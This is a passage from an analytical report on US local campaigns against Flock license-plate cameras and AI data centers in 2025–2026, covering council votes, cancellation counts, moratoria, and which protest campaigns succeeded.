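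Residents could take such findings to their city council, which had the power to block a contract. Campaigners against ICE's suppliers had no comparable body to appeal to. A city has to approve or renew its contract, usually at a meeting where anyone can speak. EFF finds that successful campaigns in 2025 combined a committed council member, organized residents who demanded "no cameras" instead of better rules, and research on when contracts came up for renewal and how the supplier had broken its commitments.

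Flagstaff, Arizona, shows why the demand for no cameras mattered. Its police tried to keep their 36 cameras by leaving the state and national networks, sharing data with only two local agencies, and deleting it after 14 days instead of 30. Mayor Becky Daggett had hoped these limits would be enough. But residents kept objecting at a council meeting in December 2025, Daggett concluded that the city had lost their trust, and the council ended the contract. If the campaigners had asked only for stricter rules, they would probably have got them, and the cameras would have stayed.

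San Diego's city council decided to end the city's Flock camera contract after a local campaign and a police scandal. A city ordinance requires the council to review police surveillance technology every year, and it had approved the cameras in 2025. After months of complaints from residents, council member Stephen Whitburn withdrew support in October 2026, and a committee voted to end the contract. It then emerged that police had used the cameras in an internal investigation to track an officer and a domestic violence victim with whom the officer was allegedly having an inappropriate relationship. Police said this was an authorized use. Two more members changed sides, which gave opponents enough votes to override a veto, and on 16 November the council voted unanimously to end the contract, according to PANA's *San Diego City Council votes to end Flock contract* (2026), a local advocacy group's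 repost of an NBC 7 report.

As at Microsoft, a specific case of misuse persuaded people whom general arguments had not. But the residents had already won over a committee, and they filled the council chamber on the night of the vote. Without them, the council could have responded to the scandal with an audit, which one of the two late converts had also requested.

Councils also had little to lose by giving in. Tempe, Arizona's contract, for example, was worth $80,000. A city that cancels loses whatever help the cameras gave its police, but it doesn't lose a business, and its council members have to face the angry residents again at the next election. Flock had far more to lose, but it couldn't vote on whether to cancel. In Luders's terms, the councils' concession cost was low and their disruption cost, though political, was real.

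Flock's own conduct made it easier for councils to cancel. Langley called DeFlock "terroristic" in September 2025 and told customers the next month that they were under attack from activists who wanted to "normalize lawlessness". Jim Williams, the police chief of Staunton, Virginia, wrote back that local citizens were raising concerns and that this was "democracy in action". Staunton dropped Flock a few days later. In October 2026 Maries County, Missouri, canceled after Flock's representatives missed a meeting with county officials.

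### How many places have left

No single count covers the whole period, and the existing counts use different criteria. The *Flock Termination Tracker*, kept by Secure Justice, an Oakland group opposed to mass surveillance, includes suspensions. The Institute for Justice leaves out places that only paused their cameras or switched suppliers, but it includes contracts with Flock's competitors.

| As of | Who counted | What they counted | Total |
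|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Michigan Public | Places that turned off cameras or canceled since the start of 2025 | At least 30 |
| 26 August 2026 | DeFlock | Cities that moved to cancel or reject contracts | More than 90 |
| Late August 2026 | Secure Justice | Terminations, suspensions and non-renewals since 2021 | 214 |
| 22 October 2026 | Institute for Justice | Cancellations since the start of 2025 | 284 |

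DeFlock's figure, cited in *Flock is going from the center of the surveillance debate* (Gioino, 2026), was probably too low. Secure Justice started counting earlier, but that explains only part of the difference, because it counted 165 departures in 2026 alone by late August, 90 of them that month. The Institute for Justice's total may be slightly too high, since it lists Newburgh, New York, in both September and October for what looks like the same decision. Even allowing for these possible errors, departures rose very steeply in the summer of 2026.

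Cities continued to end their contracts with Flock into the winter. Renton, Washington, ended its contract for 24 cameras on 2 November (KIRO 7, 2026, *City of Renton ends Flock camera contract*). A week later, after dozens of residents spoke at a hearing, the council in Columbia, Missouri, voted 5–2 not to renew its contract (Matos, 2026, *Columbia City Council votes not to renew contract with Flock Safety*). On 2 December, the council president in Columbus, Ohio, announced that the city would let its contract expire on Christmas Day (Focal News, 2026, *Columbus City Council Closes Door on Flock License Plate Reader Contract*).

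Some of these departures resulted from state decisions rather than pressure from local residents. At the end of August, Florida barred plate readers from state highways, and the governor of Texas stopped state agencies from paying for Flock cameras. Several Florida sheriffs then ended their contracts, according to The Record's *Where the backlash against Flock Safety is having the biggest impact*. The Institute for Justice lists 89 cancellations for September and October. The reasons given include the loss of state funding or a state ban in five cases, and objections from residents or the wider public in about 30. In other cases, they include cost, misuse elsewhere or doubts about who could see the data.

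Local governments that drop Flock can also lead others to drop it. Richmond, Virginia, decided not to renew because the cameras were "less useful" now that other local governments had stopped using them. The network that attracted police to Flock could therefore shrink faster as more places leave.

Most of Flock's network remains so far, though. Flock says that more than 5,000 law enforcement agencies use its technology and that it has over 120,000 cameras. The 284 local governments equal about 6 percent of 5,000, but the two counts aren't directly comparable, because one local government can contain several agencies and a few of the 284 used other suppliers. Cameras would be a better measure, but nobody has published a total for the ones that cities turned off. Eight cities that canceled had 327 cameras between them, ranging from eight in Oak Park, Illinois, to 150 in El Paso, Texas. If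 the other places averaged the same number, roughly 11,600 cameras would be gone, or about a tenth of Flock's total. Leaving out El Paso lowers the estimate to 6 percent.

Flock also says it is growing. In August Langley said the company would add seven new customers in 2026 for each one that left (MPR News, 2026, *As Flock battles public scrutiny, other police surveillance companies see an opening*). About a week later a spokesperson, Courtney Terlecki, put the ratio at ten to one (TechSpot, 2026, *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace*). Terlecki's ratio compares new city partnerships with "nonrenewals", which may exclude contracts that cities ended early. About two-thirds of the 89 recent cancellations were early terminations.

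The ratios are hard to believe if they cover every departure. With 165 departures by late August, a ratio of ten to one would mean about 1,650 new partnerships in eight months. Flock did not say how many customers it had added, and its public total was "more than 5,000" in both February and August. Flock may still have been growing, but probably much more slowly than its ratios suggest.

### Damage to cameras

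Most of this campaign was petitioning. The direct action came from people who blocked, broke or stole cameras. Brady O'Rourke blocked one in Crystal, Minnesota, by standing beside it a few times a week and holding a sign in front of it. Anderson (2026), in *Amid intense backlash, people are vandalizing Flock surveillance cameras*, found local news reports of vandalism in at least 36 states.

Damaging the cameras carries a serious legal risk. Langley has warned that it is a felony, and police have gone looking for the people responsible. In Florida, officers put up a fake Flock camera and charged a man with three felonies for destroying it. Freeman says DeFlock instead encourages people to oppose surveillance "legally and respectfully", and the group's organizers said more than 25,000 people had signed up for protests and education sessions during a week of action in August.

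There is some evidence that damage influenced officials. Greenport, New York, announced that it would not renew its camera contract after vandalism and an intense public debate, though a police sergeant said the cameras did not meet the department's needs. Cave Creek, Arizona, cited the theft of a camera as one reason for ending its program, along with privacy concerns and misuse elsewhere. Public works crews took down the remaining cameras for safekeeping.

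Greenport's entry is the only one of the 89 recent entries in the Institute for Justice's list that mentions vandalism. Officials have good reason not to credit vandals, so vandalism may have influenced more towns than the list shows. But many of those towns had weeks or months of public opposition, which would have been enough to explain their votes. Police in Crystal likewise said in September that they were ending their involvement because residents had raised privacy concerns. O'Rourke's sign may have helped to raise those concerns, but it could block only one camera, and only while O'Rourke stood there.

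### After the contract ends

Flock's cameras sometimes keep running after a vote to cancel the contract. *Flock Won't Take No For An Answer* (Hughes, 2026) reports that the company has ignored some requests to remove its equipment, so police departments have unplugged or taken down cameras themselves. Dayton, Ohio, and Evanston, Illinois, covered theirs with trash bags, according to 404 Media. Los Angeles police announced in July 2026 that they would not renew their contract because of a dispute over who owned the data, but they were still negotiating with Flock in September.

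Some cities have replaced Flock with one of its competitors. Denver's council unanimously rejected an extension of the Flock contract, but Mayor Mike Johnston extended it anyway, according to EFF. In February 2026, after more protest, the city dropped Flock and later signed a one-year deal with Axon, best known for Tasers and police body cameras. The new contract shortened data retention from 30 days to 21, restricted sharing and banned federal access.

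Changing suppliers did little by itself to protect anyone. Axon lets police keep data for as long as they like unless a contract says otherwise, and it sells equipment to the Department of Homeland Security. Motorola Solutions, another large supplier, has a contract that lets ICE search its plate database directly. Stanley argues that Denver could probably have got the same terms from any company, including Flock. People in Denver who wanted to keep federal agents out therefore won a real concession, but those who wanted no cameras did not.

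Customers seem to have switched suppliers less often here than in the campaigns against military and immigration contracts. The 284 cancellations exclude places that switched, and some councils rejected the alternatives. Englewood, Colorado, turned down Axon cameras when it canceled Flock's, and Albany, California, voted against Motorola's. Tempe said it would not look for another company. The council in Alexandria, Virginia, planned to write rules for any future surveillance technology, and the vice mayor said this was not a way to change suppliers (Belmore, 2026, *Alexandria cancels Flock contract; license plate cameras go dark Friday*). Unlike with Project Maven, protesters in these cities had persuaded the customer, which no longer wanted the product.

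Even so, plate readers are only one of the surveillance tools police use. The night San Diego's council ended the Flock contract, it also withdrew approval for the city's camera-equipped streetlights but let police keep dozens of other surveillance technologies. Andrew Ferguson, a law professor at George Washington University, thinks systems combining facial recognition, drones and other tools are a bigger threat to privacy than plate readers alone, yet they have drawn almost no large protests.

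Flock also changed its product in mid-August 2026. It cut its default retention period from 30 days to seven, made its system for detecting misuse mandatory and required officers to enter a case code before searching. These are concessions to critics who wanted tighter rules, and they apply even in places where nobody protested. But they are easy to get around, because a customer can still keep data for up to a year if an elected official or governing body approves, and a case code doesn't prove that a case is genuine. DeFlock rejected all the changes, saying of the cameras, "They are coming down." The changes evidently did not calm people down, since Secure Justice recorded four times as many departures that month as in July.

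### Do the cameras solve crimes?

Police have a serious argument for keeping the cameras. Flock says its cameras helped with about a million investigations and helped find about 10,000 missing people over a year. They helped police locate the suspect in the December 2025 shooting at Brown University, who was found dead in a New Hampshire storage facility. A former police chief in Dunwoody, Georgia, credits them with helping solve hundreds of cases. Austin, Texas, ended its contract in June 2025. In May 2026 its Democratic mayor, Kirk Watson, said the technology could have helped police find three suspects in a citywide shooting spree more quickly (Axios, *Behind the massive blowback against Flock cameras*).

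Tempe's mayor, Corey Woods, accepted that the cameras had helped the city's police, and monthly audits had found no misuse. He still supported canceling because he thought the risk of misuse was too great.

The company's numbers don't show how many of those million investigations would have failed without the cameras, because police often have other leads. They also don't measure the harm to everyone else. Flock's cameras scan about 20 billion vehicles a month, so by the company's own figures they make about 240,000 scans for every investigation they assist. Mistakes add to that harm. A California police department found in 2024 that 71 percent of the alerts it analyzed came from misread plates. According to an inspector general's audit, Los Angeles police investigated 161 car owners in two months because Flock wrongly flagged their vehicles as stolen.

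A preliminary study suggests that the cameras deter car theft, a benefit that would not show up in counts of solved cases. The cancellations should make such effects easier to study, because researchers can now compare car thefts and solved cases in hundreds of places that turned their cameras off with those in similar places that kept them. Researchers will have to account for cameras in neighboring towns, which can help a city without cameras by spotting cars stolen there.

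## Local opposition to data centers, 2023–2026

City councils and county boards, which decided whether police could keep Flock's cameras, also decide whether developers may build data centers. These buildings hold the computers that train and run AI models, and the largest use as much electricity as a city. Since 2023, residents across the United States have persuaded many local governments to reject proposed data centers. Some developers have built despite a rejection, as in Tucson, Arizona, and Saline Township, Michigan.

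### What a data center needs from a town

A developer needs a large piece of land and zoning that allows a data center on it. The computers need a great deal of power and some means of cooling, which often means water, and the developer usually wants a tax break as well. Different public bodies control these things, so opponents have several possible veto points. Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, the first report from a group that tracks these disputes, describes fights over most of them:

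| What the developer needs | Who usually decides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Zoning | City council or county board | Peculiar, Missouri, took data centers out of its zoning code, which ended a $1.5 billion project |
| A special permit | Planning commission, then the council on appeal | Santa Clara, California, refused a permit and granted it about five months later |
| Power lines and substations | State regulator | Residents near Alexandria, Virginia, turned to fighting the power lines after the county gave the building initial approval |
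| Tax terms | County board | Newly elected officials in King George County, Virginia, voted to renegotiate an agreement with Amazon |

Water is the other item, and it was the one that mattered in Tucson.

The zoning vote is usually the opponents' best chance, because the developer can't build without approval and residents can attend in large numbers. If the land already has the right zoning, a developer can build "by right", without a vote, and opponents have to find something else to challenge.

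Residents have also replaced local officials who supported data centers. In June 2023, voters in Cascade Locks, Oregon, recalled two port officials who had supported a $100 million data center, and the new board canceled the project the next month. In Warrenton, Virginia, every council member who had backed an Amazon data center had lost their seat by the end of 2024.

Little of this is direct action. The small groups that Data Center Watch describes mostly write letters and speak at public meetings, and larger organizations lobby and sue. Like the opponents of plate readers, they petition officials who need local votes and can legally refuse. But refusing a data center costs a council more than refusing plate readers, because the council may give up a large source of tax revenue.

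### Tucson turns down Project Blue

Project Blue was a plan by the developer Beale Infrastructure for a data center campus on 290 acres just outside Tucson. New Project Media's *ZONING* describes it as a $3.6 billion project linked to Amazon's cloud business. It would have needed 400 to 600 megawatts, and a second site could have raised that to 1,300. According to This Is Tucson, it would have been the largest customer of both the local power company and the city's water utility.

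On 17 June 2025 the Pima County supervisors approved rezoning the land to allow data centers and agreed to sell it to Beale. The City of Tucson's *Project Blue*, an information page for residents, says that the sale depended on Tucson annexing the site. Beale wanted annexation because it would give the site access to city water. Only the city council could approve this, so the county's condition meant that opponents could block the sale by persuading the council to vote against annexation.

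Beale tried to address concerns about water in advance by promising that the campus would be "net water positive". This meant that Beale would pay for projects that saved or supplied more water than the campus used. A development agreement with the city would have made the promise binding.

The council met on 6 August with more than 100 opponents in the room and voted unanimously to end the annexation. It told the city manager, Tim Thomure, to stop all work on Project Blue.

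Tucson Spotlight's *Project Blue not dead yet, Tucson officials warn* reports that council member Nikki Lee warned in a newsletter the day before the vote that Beale's representatives had told her they would build in the region whatever the council decided. After the vote, AZ Luminaria (2025) also pointed out that Beale could still build outside the city.

Beale did that on the same site, which the county had already rezoned. The county had made its sale of the land conditional on annexation, but Beale is now building there, so the condition evidently no longer applies.

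The campus next needed a contract with Tucson Electric Power, the utility serving the area. That contract required approval from the Arizona Corporation Commission, the state's utility regulator, rather than from the city. On 3 December 2025 the commission approved it by a vote of 4–1. In the Arizona Corporation Commission (2025) announcement, Commissioner Lea Márquez Peterson said the utility "has an obligation to serve all customers within their territory". The commission saw its job as checking that the contract met the rules and protected other customers, and it did not consider whether Tucson wanted a data center.

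Opponents asked for a rehearing. The commission took no action for 20 days, which counts as a denial under its rules, so the decision stood (Arizona Corporation Commission, 2026). The state's attorney general, Kris Mayes, then announced plans to appeal. Her main objection is that the contract lets the utility and the developer set their own rate (Arizona Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Mayes Plans to Appeal ACC Decision*).

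Beale still needed water and planned to get it from wells. Kunichoff (2026) reports in *Project Blue aims for 2028 finish as data center proposals multiply* that crews had cleared the site and drilled the wells by December 2026. The company that owns the wells has state permits to pump 96 acre-feet of groundwater a year, or about 31 million gallons. Beale says the first phase could be finished by the end of 2028.

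The council had controlled annexation and city water, but Beale turned out to need neither. Tucson's residents kept the campus off the city's water system, which had been one of their main worries, but they lost the agreement that would have bound Beale to replace the water it used. Two days after the vote, Beale canceled its plans to expand the city's reclaimed water system (Beale Infrastructure, 2025).

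The project may also have lost its customer. In December 2025 the Arizona Daily Star reported, citing three anonymous sources, that Amazon had dropped out. Nobody has shown that the opposition drove Amazon away. A Beale vice president told the commission that the company was confident it would have another customer by the time the campus opened, according to AZ Luminaria (2025).

The nearest thing to direct action came in July 2026, when a Tucson recycling and green-waste business stopped supplying water to the construction crews after a public backlash (Cree 2026, *Tucson business halts water sales to Project Blue contractor*). The builders evidently found other water, since work was still going on in the autumn.

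Meanwhile, more developers arrived. In *What is Project Gravel?*, Ferguson (2026) used public records to show that county staff had spent months quietly evaluating another large data center, on 160 acres also outside any city. In neighboring Cochise County, Elon Musk's SpaceX wants to build a $50 billion AI campus, and the proposal has a hearing on 9 December 2026 (Migoya, 2026, *Elon Musk picks a big name for massive AI data center*).

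### A lawsuit in Saline Township

In September 2025 the board of Saline Township, a farming community near Ann Arbor, Michigan, voted 4–1 against rezoning farmland for a campus that the developer Related Digital wanted to build for OpenAI and Oracle. Unlike Tucson's council, the board controlled the site's zoning, so Related Digital could not simply build without its approval.

Within days the developer and the landowners sued, accusing the township of exclusionary zoning. Michigan law generally doesn't let a local government ban a type of land use entirely if there is a demonstrated need for it in the area. The township had set aside no land for data centers, which made it vulnerable to that argument. It might have won, but it would have had to pay lawyers to fight a much richer opponent, and if it lost, a judge could have allowed the campus on terms the township had no part in writing.

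In October the board settled through a consent judgment, an agreement that a judge approves and can enforce as a court order. It let the campus go ahead with conditions on noise, water and other matters, and the developer agreed to pay about $14 million for local purposes, including fire services and farmland preservation. Construction began weeks later. In December state regulators approved the power contracts.

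In Luders's model, protesters normally raise the cost of holding out. Here the developer raised that cost for the township. Residents had made refusal the popular choice, but the lawsuit made it very expensive, and a small board with a small budget gave in within weeks. The payments and conditions were worth something to the township, but the residents who had asked for a refusal didn't get what they wanted.

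A local government is much safer from this kind of lawsuit if it has already decided where data centers may go and on what terms. That is one reason so many have declared moratoria.

### Counting blocked and delayed projects

No public register lists the data centers that opponents have stopped, so most reporting relies on Data Center Watch. According to Exponent (2025), 10a Labs, a firm that does research for AI companies, owns Data Center Watch. Analysts use language models to help them search local news, government filings, petitions and social media. Data Center Watch publishes a free summary of each report and sells the full version, and its newsletter covers the "political risks" to projects. It therefore has some reason to make the risk look large, but no reason to make activists look good.

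The group counts a project as blocked if officials refuse a permit or the developer withdraws in response to opposition. It counts a project as delayed if it has missed its original timetable but the developer is still seeking approval. Most headlines combine the two totals, which is misleading because a delayed project may still open a few months late.

Of the $64 billion in projects covered by the first report, published in 2025, $46 billion was delayed and only $18 billion was blocked. The $24.7 billion Digital Gateway in Prince William County, Virginia, which was delayed by lawsuits, made up more than half of the delayed amount. At least three of the ten delayed projects had already won the main vote they needed.

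Some developers whose projects were blocked later proposed similar ones. The largest blocked project was a $14 billion plan by the developer Tract near Phoenix, which made up almost four-fifths of the total value of blocked projects. Tract withdrew it in May 2024 and announced a similar project nearby three months later, this time with the mayor's support. Data Center Watch treats a new proposal at a different site as a separate project, so the original stayed on the blocked list. In Virginia, DC Blox withdrew a $500 million proposal and later proposed a smaller project on the same site. Without the two withdrawn proposals, the blocked total is $3.3 billion.

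Other errors make the total too low. Three of the 16 projects had no published value, so they added nothing to it. A fourth, in Santa Clara, is counted at $79 million, the price the developer paid for the property.

Later counts are much higher:

| Period | Who counted | Projects | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| About two years to March 2025 | Data Center Watch | 16 | $64 billion blocked or delayed |
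| All of 2025 | Data Center Watch | Dozens | $156 billion blocked or delayed |
| January–March 2026 | Data Center Watch | 75 | $130 billion blocked or delayed |
| April–June 2026 | Data Center Watch | 45 | $68 billion blocked or delayed |
| July–September 2026 | Relae | 16 | $64 billion stopped |

The 2025 figure comes from Data Center Watch's *Q3-Q4 2025 UPDATE*, which also gives it as $152 billion. It overlaps with the first report by three months, and a project delayed in one quarter and blocked in the next could be counted twice, so adding the rows together would not give a reliable total.

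Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* called the first quarter of 2026 a "structural shift rather than a cyclical spike". It counted 833 active opposition groups in 49 states, up from 396 at the end of 2025. In the next quarter, the value of disrupted projects fell by almost half and the number of groups rose only to 843, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). The claim of a structural shift therefore looks premature, at least when measured by project value. The dollar totals vary widely because a few very large projects dominate them. Data Center Watch's *Q2 2025 UPDATE* valued the projects disrupted in three months of 2025 at $98 billion, nearly two-thirds of that year's total.

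Even so, opponents were still disrupting a large share of new projects in the spring of 2026. TechSpot reports that the 45 affected projects were more than half of the large developments that Data Center Watch began tracking that quarter. Data Center Watch presumably hears about contested projects sooner than uncontested ones, so the share among all new data centers was probably lower.

Relae, a climate company formerly called Carbon Direct, publishes a more useful figure because it counts only cancellations. It found that community opposition stopped 16 projects in the third quarter of 2026, up from seven a year earlier (Johnson (2026), in *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled*). Local governments formally denied seven and ruled out four through zoning bans, while developers withdrew the other five (McLaren (2026), in *Data center cancellations double*). Relae's total of $64 billion happens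 to match the one in Data Center Watch's first report, but Relae's consists entirely of projects canceled in a single quarter. By this measure, the opposition has become far more effective since 2024. Relae's count doesn't indicate how many of those developers will try again, as Tract did.

Other factors also hold projects up, and Data Center Watch itself warns that blaming only local opposition "oversimplifies a complex landscape". In February 2026 the research firm Sightline Climate looked at 140 projects due for completion that year, with a combined demand of 16 gigawatts. It expected 30 to 50 percent of them to be late and listed limited power supplies and shortages of grid equipment alongside community opposition (Hiar 2026, *Data center construction delays grow*). A developer facing a two-year wait for a grid connection may also find it convenient to blame local opposition, or to withdraw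 quietly when residents object.

SemiAnalysis, which sells its own data on the industry, thinks claims of mass delay are badly wrong. It argues that they come from treating unfounded announcements as real plans and misunderstanding how long construction takes. It agrees that some projects are late or canceled, but found others on time. Its point about announcements also applies to counts of projects stopped by local opposition, which can include campuses that nobody was going to fund.

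### Moratoria and ballot measures

Since early 2026, opponents have increasingly tried to stop data centers before developers propose them. State legislators filed more than 300 bills about data centers in the first six weeks of the year, and lawmakers in 14 states proposed statewide moratoria. Maine came within one House vote of adopting the first. New York Governor Kathy Hochul later began a one-year pause on new hyperscale data centers, the very large ones that companies such as Amazon and Google use. Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit and a pause on connecting data centers to the grid.

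Local governments have moved faster than states. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) lists several that acted without a project in front of them:

- Santa Fe County, New Mexico, paused new construction for 18 months.
- Superior, Wisconsin, adopted a one-year moratorium after Google proposed a $2 billion data center in the neighboring town of Hermantown, Minnesota.
- Harpersville, Alabama, chose six months, after developers had approached nearby towns.
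- Independence County, Arkansas, shut data centers out through 2031 because of its limited water supply.

The board of Loudoun County, Virginia, voted in September to pause new data center applications, according to Data Center Dynamics. This is the most striking case because Loudoun has more data centers than anywhere else in the world and depends heavily on the taxes they pay.

Most of these measures are temporary, and officials usually say they need the time to write rules on noise, water, power and distance from homes. A moratorium delays construction and gives opponents a second chance to argue their case, but officials may well approve the data center afterward. It also generally doesn't affect existing data centers. For a place like Saline Township, which needs protection from lawsuits, the rules would be more useful than the delay.

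On 3 November 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centers, by CNBC's count, and nearly all of the results went against the industry. Dozens of cities approved restrictions or bans, according to AFP's *'We're not for sale'* (2026). Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026) names Harwood, North Dakota, as the industry's only win. In September, Data Center Watch had listed only 17 measures that had advanced during the 2026 election cycle, so either many more qualified late or CNBC counted more kinds of measure.

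The votes were near-unanimous partly because measures tend to reach the ballot in towns where residents are already angry. But a poll reported in TechRadar's *59% of American oppose AI data centers being built in their community* found that a majority of Americans oppose having a data center nearby. Opposition also crosses party lines. Data Center Watch found that 55 percent of the politicians who had publicly opposed large data centers in their districts by early 2025 were Republicans and 45 percent were Democrats.

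A restriction that voters have approved is probably harder to reverse than a council's decision, because politicians hesitate to overturn a popular vote. It still applies in only one place, and a court can strike it down if it conflicts with state law. In races for office, Data Center Watch found limited evidence that a candidate's position on data centers consistently determines the result.

### Promises about power bills

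Most opponents don't talk about the risks of advanced AI. Data Center Watch lists their common complaints as higher utility bills, water use, noise, falling property values and the loss of green space. The Online Citizen's *Data center opposition blocks US$130 billion in projects in record first quarter* (2026) also describes energy, water and noise as central concerns. Conservatives more often object to tax breaks, and people on the left to environmental damage, but both worry about the power grid.

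The complaint about bills comes from how utilities recover their costs. A large data center may need new power lines, a substation and sometimes a new power plant. The utility pays for these and recovers the money over decades through rates that regulators approve. If regulators spread the cost over all customers, households pay part of it. Households can also pay if the data center closes early or never uses the power it reserved, because the utility still has to recover what it spent. Fortune (2026) quoted one resident, Lorraine McAvoy, as saying that the cost of such improvements "doesn't go to the developer".

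A data center that pays its full share can lower other people's bills by helping to cover the grid's fixed costs. But Tucson residents had little reason to expect this. While the commission was considering Project Blue's contract, Tucson Electric Power was separately asking it to approve rates that would raise residential bills by an average of 14 percent.

AI companies have responded to this complaint with promises. In January 2026 Microsoft published *Community-First AI Infrastructure*, in which it promised to pay electricity rates high enough to cover the cost of its power, stop asking for local property tax breaks and replenish more water than it uses. The next month Anthropic promised to pay for the grid upgrades that its data centers need. In March several of the largest companies signed a similar pledge at the White House.

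The opposition very likely caused these promises, since the companies made them as protests were surging and aimed them at residents' complaints. The promises also cost the companies little. Computer chips cost far more than power lines, so paying a bit more for electricity is worth it if a campus opens six months sooner.

But residents can't enforce such promises unless a regulator writes them into a contract or a rate, just as Google's employees couldn't enforce its weapons pledge. Some states are doing that. South Dakota's governor, Larry Rhoden, signed two bills in 2026 that put new requirements on large data centers, including a requirement to cover infrastructure costs, according to Data Center Watch. Even then, it can be hard to tell whether a contract secures what was promised, as the disagreement between Arizona's regulator and its attorney general over Project Blue shows.

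### Less computing capacity, or the same amount elsewhere?

Some AI safety groups see residents who oppose data centers as allies. However, those residents may be satisfied if a local vote sends a data center to another county, while anyone who wants to slow AI development gains only if the computers come online later or not at all.

There is good evidence that developers respond to opposition by changing a project's site or design. Tract found another site near Phoenix within three months. Beale kept its site but changed its water supply. After officials in Chesterton, Indiana, reconsidered a $1.3 billion project, the developer Provident withdrew it and tried neighboring Burns Harbor, where residents also fought it. Data centers for training AI models are especially easy to move. S&P Global notes that in theory they can be built wherever there is electricity, even far from any town. It says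 it is less clear how much of the work of answering users' requests could be moved to such places.

Few sites can quickly get several hundred megawatts of electricity, so a developer who loses one may wait years for another. Residents there may object too, since every state but Hawaii now has opposition groups. Developers could easily build elsewhere when only a few towns refused, but statewide action in New York and Texas is much harder to avoid. However, a pause in Texas that ends after an audit will probably do little lasting damage.

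Planned capital spending suggests that construction has continued very quickly. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026) reports that Amazon planned to spend about $220 billion in 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. These plans add up to roughly $740 billion. Data Center Watch's total for the first half of the year, $198 billion, would be 27 percent of that sum.

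That percentage is almost meaningless. Suppose a company plans to build a $10 billion campus evenly over five years. If a county delays the campus, Data Center Watch adds all $10 billion to its total for that quarter, but only $2 billion would have counted toward the company's spending that year. The four companies' capital spending is also worldwide and includes things other than data centers, such as Amazon's warehouses. Many disputed projects belong to developers like Tract and Beale, whose spending isn't in those figures. The $198 billion also combines canceled projects with delayed ones.

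Megawatts and opening dates would allow a better comparison, but nobody publishes them for the projects that opponents have stopped. Sightline's estimate comes closest. If the late projects are of average size, 30 to 50 percent of the 16 gigawatts due in 2026, or about 5 to 8 gigawatts, will not open on time. Local opposition accounts for an unknown but probably minor part of that, because projects due to open in 2026 generally got their permits before the opposition became so strong.

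For the same reason, record spending in 2026 doesn't prove that the opposition has failed. Project Blue went before Tucson's council in 2025 and won't open until 2028 at the earliest. Most of the 16 projects that Relae counted in the third quarter of 2026 would have come online around then or later, so any capacity shortage they cause can't show up yet. So far the opposition has probably moved and delayed more computing capacity than it has prevented. It could prevent a good deal from 2028 onward if statewide limits last and the towns that voted in November hold out against lawsuits like the one in Saline Township.

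## What separates the campaigns that won from those that lost

Tucson's council and Saline Township's board both voted against a data center, and developers went ahead with both anyway. Other campaigns also won a decision without getting what they wanted from it. The main ones stood as follows in early December 2026:

| Campaign | Main demand | Form of action | Who could decide | Concession | Did it last? | Substitution |
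|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polaroid, 1970–77 | Leave South Africa | Rallies, boycott | Polaroid | Ended government sales; left in 1977 | Distributor broke the sales ban; exit apparently lasted | Others already supplied most of the film |
| San Francisco shuttles, 2013–16 | Halt evictions, fund housing | Blockades | City, companies | $6.8 million for free transit | Yes | Shuttles kept running |
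| Google's Berlin campus, 2016–18 | No campus | Noise protests, brief occupation | Google | Let nonprofits use the building | Apparently | Google grew elsewhere in Berlin |
| Amazon in Queens, 2017–19 | No subsidized headquarters | Rallies, hearings, brief occupation | Amazon, state board | Withdrew | Yes | Offices in Manhattan and other cities |
| Google and Maven, 2018 | End the contract and weapons work | Petition, refusals to work, resignations | Google | Let the contract expire; made a weapons pledge | Pledge ended in 2025 | Palantir |
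| Google's classified work, 2026 | Refuse it | Letters, later resignations | Google | None | – | – |
| Chef and ICE, 2019 | Cancel the contract | Withdrawal of code | Chef | Promised not to renew | Unclear since the company's sale | ICE had alternatives |
| GitHub and ICE, 2019 | Cancel the contract | Letter, resignations | GitHub, Microsoft | None | – | – |
| Amazon, Palantir and ICE, 2018–26 | Drop ICE | Sit-ins, marches, student pledge | The companies | None on the contracts | – | – |
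| Amazon's facial recognition, 2018–21 | Stop sales to police | Research, petitions | Amazon | Paused police use | Extended with no end date | Clearview AI, NEC |
| Project Nimbus, 2021–26 | Leave the contract | Sit-ins | Google, Amazon | None | – | – |
| Microsoft and Israel's military, 2024–26 | Cut all ties | Sit-ins, encampment | Microsoft | Cut some services to one unit | No sign of reversal | Reported move to Amazon |
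| Flock cameras, 2025–26 | Remove them | Petitions, some vandalism | Local governments | Hundreds of cancellations | Mostly too recent to judge | Some cities switched suppliers |
| Project Blue, Tucson, 2025 | No data center | Public meetings | City council | Refused annexation | Yes, but building began | Same site, different water |
| Saline Township, 2025 | No data center | Public meetings | Township board | Refused rezoning | Reversed within weeks | Same site |

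Eleven of these 15 campaigns won something. Four factors may explain why: an outside body with a veto, a demand the company could meet without giving up much, the company's dependence on scarce workers or code, and public proof that it had broken its own rules.

### Vetoes outside the company

If an outside body can stop a project, protesters can win without persuading the company. This explains Flock's losses, since the city councils that residents lobbied were also its customers. It also explains why Amazon withdrew from Queens once it faced the prospect of an opponent on a state board that could block the project. Local governments rejected or used zoning to block 11 of the 16 data centers that Relae counted as stopped in the third quarter of 2026.

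The veto failed, however, in Tucson, where the developer could build without the city's help, and in Saline Township, where the developer sued. San Francisco's shuttle opponents dropped their environmental appeal in exchange for minor promises.

Six of the 11 successful campaigns won without an outside veto: Polaroid, Google in Berlin, Maven, Chef, Microsoft and Amazon's facial recognition business. The clearest advantage of an outside veto is that the company can't reverse the decision alone. Google ended its weapons pledge by editing its website, but Flock needs a new council vote to return to a city that canceled its contract.

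### The price of giving in

Companies tended to give in when they had little to lose, an explanation that fits more of the cases than any other. Google gave up a start-up center, Chef a small contract, and Microsoft a few subscriptions. Palantir, by contrast, kept a customer whose loss could have endangered its main business. Amazon gave up an enormous campus in Queens, but it could put most of the jobs elsewhere.

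The labor organizer Jane McAlevey reached a similar conclusion about strikes. *Tech Worker Organizing for Power and Accountability* (Boag, Suresh and colleagues, 2022) quotes her rule that "High concession costs require high power." A vocal minority could win a campaign for janitors because the concessions were cheap, but nurses who want costly staffing ratios may have to strike.

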